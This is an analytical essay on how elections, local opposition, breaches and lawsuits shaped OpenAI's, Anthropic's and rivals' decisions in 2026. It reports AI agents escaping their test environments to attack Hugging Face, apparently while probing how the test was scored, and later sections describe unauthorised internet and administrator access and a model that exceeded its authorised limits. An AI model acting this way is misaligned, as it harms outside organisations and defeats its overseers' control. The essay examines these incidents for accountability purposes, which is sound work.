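Data centres provoke a different kind of anger because they use a lot of electricity and water and people live next to them. American voters passed about 28 local measures against them on 3 November 2026, according to *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it* (Gioino, 2026). Most of the measures set limits rather than banning data centres of every size. In Sunbury, Ohio, where Amazon had proposed a $2 billion campus, 79% voted to ban any data centre above 25 megawatts. Grove City, also in Ohio, voted to require a public vote on each large project.

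Democrats who had called for a pause in data centre construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. An ABC News poll found that about three quarters of voters opposed new data centres in their own communities, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs* (2026) reports.

Two days after the vote, OpenAI introduced its National Community Compact in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. The compact is voluntary, and OpenAI will report on its own progress. Some of the promises could still become binding, and several resemble rules that voters had just passed or that incoming politicians wanted.

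| Promise | What could make it binding | Rule it resembles or may head off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the electricity and grid upgrades that its sites need | A contract with the utility, or terms set by a state regulator | Tighter power rules, which the next governor of Texas supports |
| Post financial guarantees so that other customers don't pay for a cancelled project | The guarantee itself, once OpenAI has posted it | A measure in Perry, Ohio, requiring guarantees from large developers that seek tax breaks |
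| Publish water and electricity use for each site | A disclosure law | Tighter water rules, also planned in Texas |
| Largely stop signing secrecy agreements with officials | A ban on such agreements | Transparency rules that OpenAI itself proposes |
| Agree a local compact with each community | A signed contract with the town | Public votes on large projects, as in Grove City |

Gil (2026) points out in *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout* that OpenAI's promises cover only campuses it owns and operates, and that the promises on secrecy and power costs apply to future campuses. Partners build some of OpenAI's other sites. Microsoft has made its own commitments for the campuses it builds for OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Stargate Community*.

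Much of the compact predates the elections, although its timing makes it look like a reply to them. *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash* (Bass, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it had worked on the announcement for months. In January, The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026) had reported a similar promise on electricity bills, a week after Microsoft made one and cited growing local opposition. OpenAI had also already promised a yearly public report and a community compact for a project in Pike County, Ohio. The elections therefore explain little of the content, though they may have affected the final wording or the date.

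Local opposition before the election is a better explanation. It disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research group Data Center Watch, whose figures Bass cites. Residents near a proposed campus are third parties, but the officials they elect can refuse permission before construction starts, and paying for a substation costs OpenAI less than losing the site. People who live beside an existing chemical plant have much less to bargain with.

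OpenAI also published a blueprint for laws that would hold all data-centre developers to similar terms. Like the stricter SB 53 that OpenAI had asked for, these laws would also bind its rivals, and they might persuade politicians that a moratorium is unnecessary. Neither the blueprint nor the compact includes an offer to slow construction. On election night Altman posted that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should constrain progress in AI, but he did not announce any decision with the post.

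### Why visible products change sooner

Meta had strong reasons to give way quickly. Anyone could see what the Instagram feature did, so the company could not dispute the facts. Its critics wanted the feature removed, and they could check the next day whether it had been. Removing it did not delay a model or give a competitor a lead. OpenAI probably also lost little by amending its Pentagon contract during the ChatGPT boycott.

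Choices about training are much harder for the public to influence. Instagram users could see that strangers might put their photos into generated pictures, but not whether Meta had trained the model on those photos. Vergnolle cites accusations that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material, which nobody outside the company can confirm or rule out without access to the data. Changing a training run may also take months of work and computing time. By the time the effects appear in a product, critics may be unable to tell which decision caused them. Laws like California's SB 53 also leave many training decisions to the developer.

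Public anger can therefore come too late to affect the decisions that matter most. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when by one estimate tens of millions of people used the chatbot each month. A larger team might have stopped the images before anyone saw them. After people objected to the images, xAI changed what Grok would draw. But outsiders learned about the staffing only after the scandal, so they had no chance to object to it earlier.

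Even when a problem is visible and cheap to fix, a company won't necessarily fix it quickly. Anyone on X could see Grok's images, and blocking them would probably have cost xAI little, yet it resisted until governments intervened. Data centres are even more visible, but giving one up is expensive. OpenAI made concessions about who pays and what it discloses while continuing to build.

The comparison may also exaggerate the difference, because outsiders rarely hear about good decisions made in private. A company that feared a leak could drop a risky training method without telling anyone. If OpenAI had never announced its adult mode, few people would know that the company had shelved it.

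### The attacks on Altman's home

In April 2026 hostility towards AI executives turned violent. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with travelling from Texas to San Francisco, firebombing Altman's house at night and then trying to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that he had a manifesto naming AI executives as targets. Two days later someone else shot at the house from a car.

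Violence differs from reputational pressure because it doesn't damage the victim's reputation and may win the victim sympathy. It could give managers a reason to keep their plans and staff out of public view, which would make the company harder to scrutinise. It could also discredit peaceful critics if executives or politicians blamed them for the attacks.

There is little sign of either effect so far. Hours after the firebombing, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that power over AI must not become too concentrated. His reply was conciliatory, but no change in OpenAI's products or policies can be traced to the attack. Seven months later voters approved limits on data centres by large margins, so the attacks had not discredited opposition to the industry. But those voters were mostly worried about their electricity bills. People who warn that AI could cause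 a catastrophe may be easier to associate with a man who wanted to kill the people who make it.

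## The 2026 security breaches and the pauses that followed

Although the public has little influence over training, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training in August and September 2026, and OpenAI shelved a new model. The companies' own AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, so the companies had practical reasons to stop as well as reputations to protect.

### The breaches and the pauses

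An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task on its own. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, investigated in August and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

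Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

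Both companies then stopped some of their reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI stopped again, more broadly, after another incident in September.

| Company | When | What stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Stronger controls after the Hugging Face attack |
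| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Stronger controls after the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Riskier reinforcement learning; it also halted outside tests of hacking ability | Better alignment and security |
| OpenAI | 11 days, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models with tools | A research model had gained limited internet access |
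| OpenAI | Reported 28 September, no new date | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests |

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describe the company's August pauses. Anthropic described its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI gave the length of the September pause in a statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

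The training pauses were short. OpenAI's broadest pause lasted 11 days, compared with a year for bird flu researchers, and customers could still use its existing models. If a pause delays sales by as long as it lasts, 11 days would have cost the hypothetical developer in the first section about $24 million, compared with $200 million for three months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model, on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run.

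Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost more, because OpenAI gave up a planned release without setting a new date. OpenAI hasn't published a cost estimate for any of these decisions.

### What employees asked for

Some industry employees wanted a much broader slowdown. In a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the US government to pace the development of AI. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the number of signatures at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of the staff at leading developers. Her estimate, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, implies a combined staff of roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

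Even half that share would be far above the 0.5% of staff at Google's parent company who signed the April letter against classified military work. But most of its employees don't work on advanced AI, so the two percentages are not closely comparable.

The letter was also easier to sign because it asked the government to act and did not accuse the signatories' employers of anything. A chief executive could even endorse it without changing what the company did, since only the government could grant the request.

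Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, took a bigger personal risk by resigning in early September and warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the Hugging Face attack contributed to his resignation, which caught lawmakers' attention.

OpenAI's agents had carried out that attack, but Coxon was a researcher at Anthropic. A resignation directly hurts only the employer, so Coxon could influence OpenAI only through publicity and other people's reactions.

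### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for competitors.

Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match it, and said that its evaluators would have "employee-like access". Musk posted "Dario is right".

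Altman's quick reply suggests that he did not want OpenAI to look less careful than its closest rival. Coxon's warning was only days old, and reports on the Hugging Face attack had come out less than three weeks earlier. Agreeing required little of OpenAI that day, because Altman had not yet said who would come in or what they could see.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It also contains no commitment to slow down, and Trump vowed that day never to "stifle" AI.

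### Which pledges the companies carried out

Anthropic was the first to act. On 15 October, 33 days after the essay, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. It wrote that it wanted to be "publicly accountable" but could not publish everything, because some information would help attackers or competitors. Outside evaluators can review such material and publish their conclusions.

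Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Hugging Face, a victim of OpenAI's agents, was in early discussions with Anthropic and may end up inspecting it.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares two of the arrangements. METR's terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, and Apollo's come from descriptions by Mowshowitz and Apollo.

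| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and some staff |
| Publication | No prior approval needed | Two reports |
| Redactions | Limited to matters such as customer data and details of model design | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

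Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord, which six companies joined, requires only independent assessment, so it gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet than Altman's September pledge.

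The restrictions on talking to staff matter most. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits essential.

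Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she told NPR in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet existed for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. American nuclear operators, by contrast, had a common standard when INPO inspected their plants.

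The other assessors have narrower tasks. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

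By early December Anthropic had started to carry out its main pledge, and OpenAI had carried out part of the same pledge. Transluce's six weeks were not yet over and Apollo had months to go, so nobody could tell whether either would publish anything OpenAI disliked. Amodei's second step, coordination on pace, had produced proposals but no agreement among the companies.

### What caused the pauses

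OpenAI's September pause began on the day of the incident, five days before the company disclosed the incident publicly, so an outcry over it cannot have caused the pause. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, and OpenAI resumed training after fixing them. A company that mainly wanted to repair a security fault would act this way.

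OpenAI also had its own systems to protect. California's complaint, as IBTimes UK describes it, alleges that agents had gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. An agent with that access could damage or steal the company's research, so even a developer that did not care about its reputation would have had reason to stop.

Reputation may still have affected how cautious OpenAI was. After the Hugging Face attack, nobody could have called a second large attack unforeseeable, and customers and officials would probably have judged it more harshly. Faults that engineers might once have fixed during training could now seem serious enough to stop it.

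Legal risk was also a reason to pause. Bonta said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach that month, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. A company that knows investigators will read its records has good reason not to keep a risky test running. We therefore can't tell from the pauses what OpenAI would have done if it had feared only bad publicity.

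The companies' need for capital probably explains their candour about the breaches better than it explains the pauses. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bloomberg reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. Investors want new products, which discourages pausing. They also punish deception severely, as the fraud cases showed, so a company raising money has a strong reason to tell them about a breach before someone else does.

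There is little sign that staff forced OpenAI to stop. Employees addressed their letter to the government, and nothing like the threatened walkout of 2023 took place. Staff may have had more effect on OpenAI's pledge to admit evaluators. The pledge came within days after Coxon resigned, and no security emergency required it. It is the best evidence here that the opinion of colleagues and rivals changed a company's plans, though OpenAI delivered less than it had promised.

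GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify because OpenAI had commercial, legal and reputational reasons to hold it back. OpenAI found in internal tests that the model tended to exceed its authority, and held it back before it could hurt a customer, which is rare in this history. But customers wouldn't want an agent that ignores its limits, and after July a harmful release would have been very difficult to defend in court. All of OpenAI's reasons to wait concerned people it deals with as well as strangers.

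In February, Anthropic withdrew its formal promise to pause, but that summer it stopped some of its riskier training anyway. This suggests that a real breach can lead a developer to pause training even without a promise. It is weaker evidence of how a developer would respond to the danger the promise was meant to cover, in which a model becomes too capable for its safeguards before anything has gone wrong.

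### Who revealed each incident

How soon the public learned of an incident depended partly on whether anyone outside the company could reveal it.

| Incident | When it happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI acknowledged its part in July, within 11 days of identifying its agents |
| Anthropic's breaches of three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July |
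| OpenAI agents' access to Australian government websites, including a Medicare portal | June | An admission after the Hugging Face attack had become public |
| Internet access by an OpenAI research model | 20 September | OpenAI disclosed it on 25 September |
| More than 80 losses of control during OpenAI's tests | Not all dated | California's complaint, on 16 November, after OpenAI had reported them to the state |

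ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* counts OpenAI's admission in the Australian case, which concerned non-public data, among a wave of admissions set off by the Hugging Face revelations. At least two weeks must have passed between the access and the admission. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI discovered the access, so they can't tell whether it kept quiet or had failed to notice because of poor monitoring. The same is true of Anthropic's breaches in April.

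Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026) makes the more serious accusation that a testing contractor warned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in late July, and that the companies then made their disclosures one at a time over seven weeks. The claim is unverified and the source is weak. If it is true, Anthropic disclosed promptly and at least one of the others was slow to do so.

A company that finds a hidden breach has a financial reason to disclose it when

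q × H > D

where q is the chance that somebody else will reveal it, H is the loss if they do and D is the loss from owning up. With invented figures of $1 billion for H and $200 million for D, the company should own up if q is above 20%. In the Hugging Face case q was close to 1, because the victim had already announced the attack and investigators were looking for the culprit. A loss of control that never leaves the company's own network may have a much smaller q, and there the fear of disgrace favours silence.

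The first admission also made the next one easier. Once OpenAI had acknowledged its part, a rival that disclosed a similar breach stood out less, which lowered D. OpenAI's admission probably also raised q, because journalists, evaluators and victims now knew what to look for. CBS News reported that OpenAI has since cited its rivals' similar problems in its defence.

California's lawsuit may raise D again. Bonta's most striking figure, the 80 losses of control, came from OpenAI's own reports to his office. IBTimes UK notes that they were not 80 confirmed attacks. If other developers expect honest reports to end up in a complaint, they may report less or describe incidents more narrowly. The state can reply that it can demand records and that concealing them would bring a heavier penalty. This is convincing for incidents a company has recorded, but a company can also avoid looking closely enough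 to find any.

OpenAI did disclose a good deal. By 23 October it had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

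OpenAI announced the pause five days after it began, but took 22 days to announce the restart. Training resumed on 1 October, and the company made this public on 23 October. It may have needed the time to write up its findings and let software suppliers repair the flaws it had found, but for three weeks people who had read about the pause could reasonably have assumed that it was still in force.

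### The dismissed safety researchers

In the week of the White House accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, without giving details, that it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

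OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said the three researchers it fired had broken its rules on sensitive information and called their conduct a "significant breach of trust", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The researchers denied leaking OpenAI's intellectual property. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute.

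The dismissals may discourage employees from speaking candidly, whichever side is right. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that they "could be next" if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders. Employees who have read that will hesitate to approach an evaluator, especially when the rules require the evaluator to tell OpenAI they did so. An outside assessor raises q only to the extent that employees are willing to help.

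The three also wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. They asked the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor what models do. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, but it did not reinstate the three.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence

On 30 November OpenAI went further than the accord. In a statement by Altman and Brockman, it proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people). It also proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

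The company suggested perplexity as the main measure of capability, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N]

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word, and a lower figure is better. A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

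Outsiders could check a limit on perplexity only if every company tested its models on the same text, split that text into words the same way, and had not trained on it beforehand. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity alone might miss the kind of agent that caused trouble in July.

OpenAI set no figures for the limits or the thresholds, and it did not promise to stop if rivals carried on. But it had already published how the perplexity of its models had changed over time, which it described as commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz called that "an excellent sign". According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the proposal built on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

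The statement also contains OpenAI's clearest account of how caution can hurt its competitive position. OpenAI wrote that it had paused in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI" without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. It asked for shared standards so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage. OpenAI benefits from saying this, as it did from asking for a stricter SB 53, but the disadvantage is real if rivals keep training.

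### Conscience, advantage or delay

Altman presents the change as a matter of conviction. He wrote that limits on superintelligence were "not a natural position" for him and that he loved technological acceleration but loved "people more", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Mowshowitz partly supports this view because he thinks nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit evaluators. ITPro, by contrast, writes that political pressure forced the company to act. Its evidence is OpenAI's reference to the accord, but OpenAI did not say this voluntary agreement had forced it to do anything.

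Other critics think OpenAI is protecting its position. Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Korbak thinks OpenAI is using a limited programme to walk back an "awkward overpromise". In this view, the company made an attractive promise at the height of the scandal and reduced it once attention had moved to the details.

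Von Arx mainly objects that the measures are too weak to find what matters, whatever their motive. Wang wanted the government to act because she thought the industry was speeding towards AI that improves itself. For people who share her view, an 11-day pause followed by a return to the same research does not address their concern.

The evidence supports each reading for a different decision. Altman's words may be sincere, but they have not yet prevented OpenAI from building anything. Self-interest explains the gap between his September pledge and the November terms fairly well. It explains less well why OpenAI published its perplexity figures or agreed to let Apollo tell the public about its restrictions, because those disclosures gave critics material to use against OpenAI.

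Some influential people reject a general slowdown. Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a slowdown, but also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security. A chief executive can support delaying one product and still oppose a rule that would slow every company. OpenAI likewise wrote in its November statement that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

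### Planning for a public revolt

In October, Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might react to a catastrophe. Several headlines that month, including one on Freedom Bunker's same-day retelling of the article, suggested that AI companies were preparing for an angry mob.

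The executives thought a cyberattack on banking, the internet, power or water was the most likely trigger. Many unnamed people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it ran exercises on a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Companies in other industries also plan for disasters, so the exercises are not an admission that one is coming.

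Curi reports that the planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives believed that regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a first catastrophe.

The executives therefore seem to take public anger seriously, and they expect the worst of it to come after the damage. Spending on containment makes a disaster less likely, while lobbying in preparation for the backlash reduces the company's losses if one happens. A company can do both, and well-informed legislators may write better rules. But fear of the public gives a company a reason to pay for lobbying even when the lobbying does nothing for the people who would lose their power or water.
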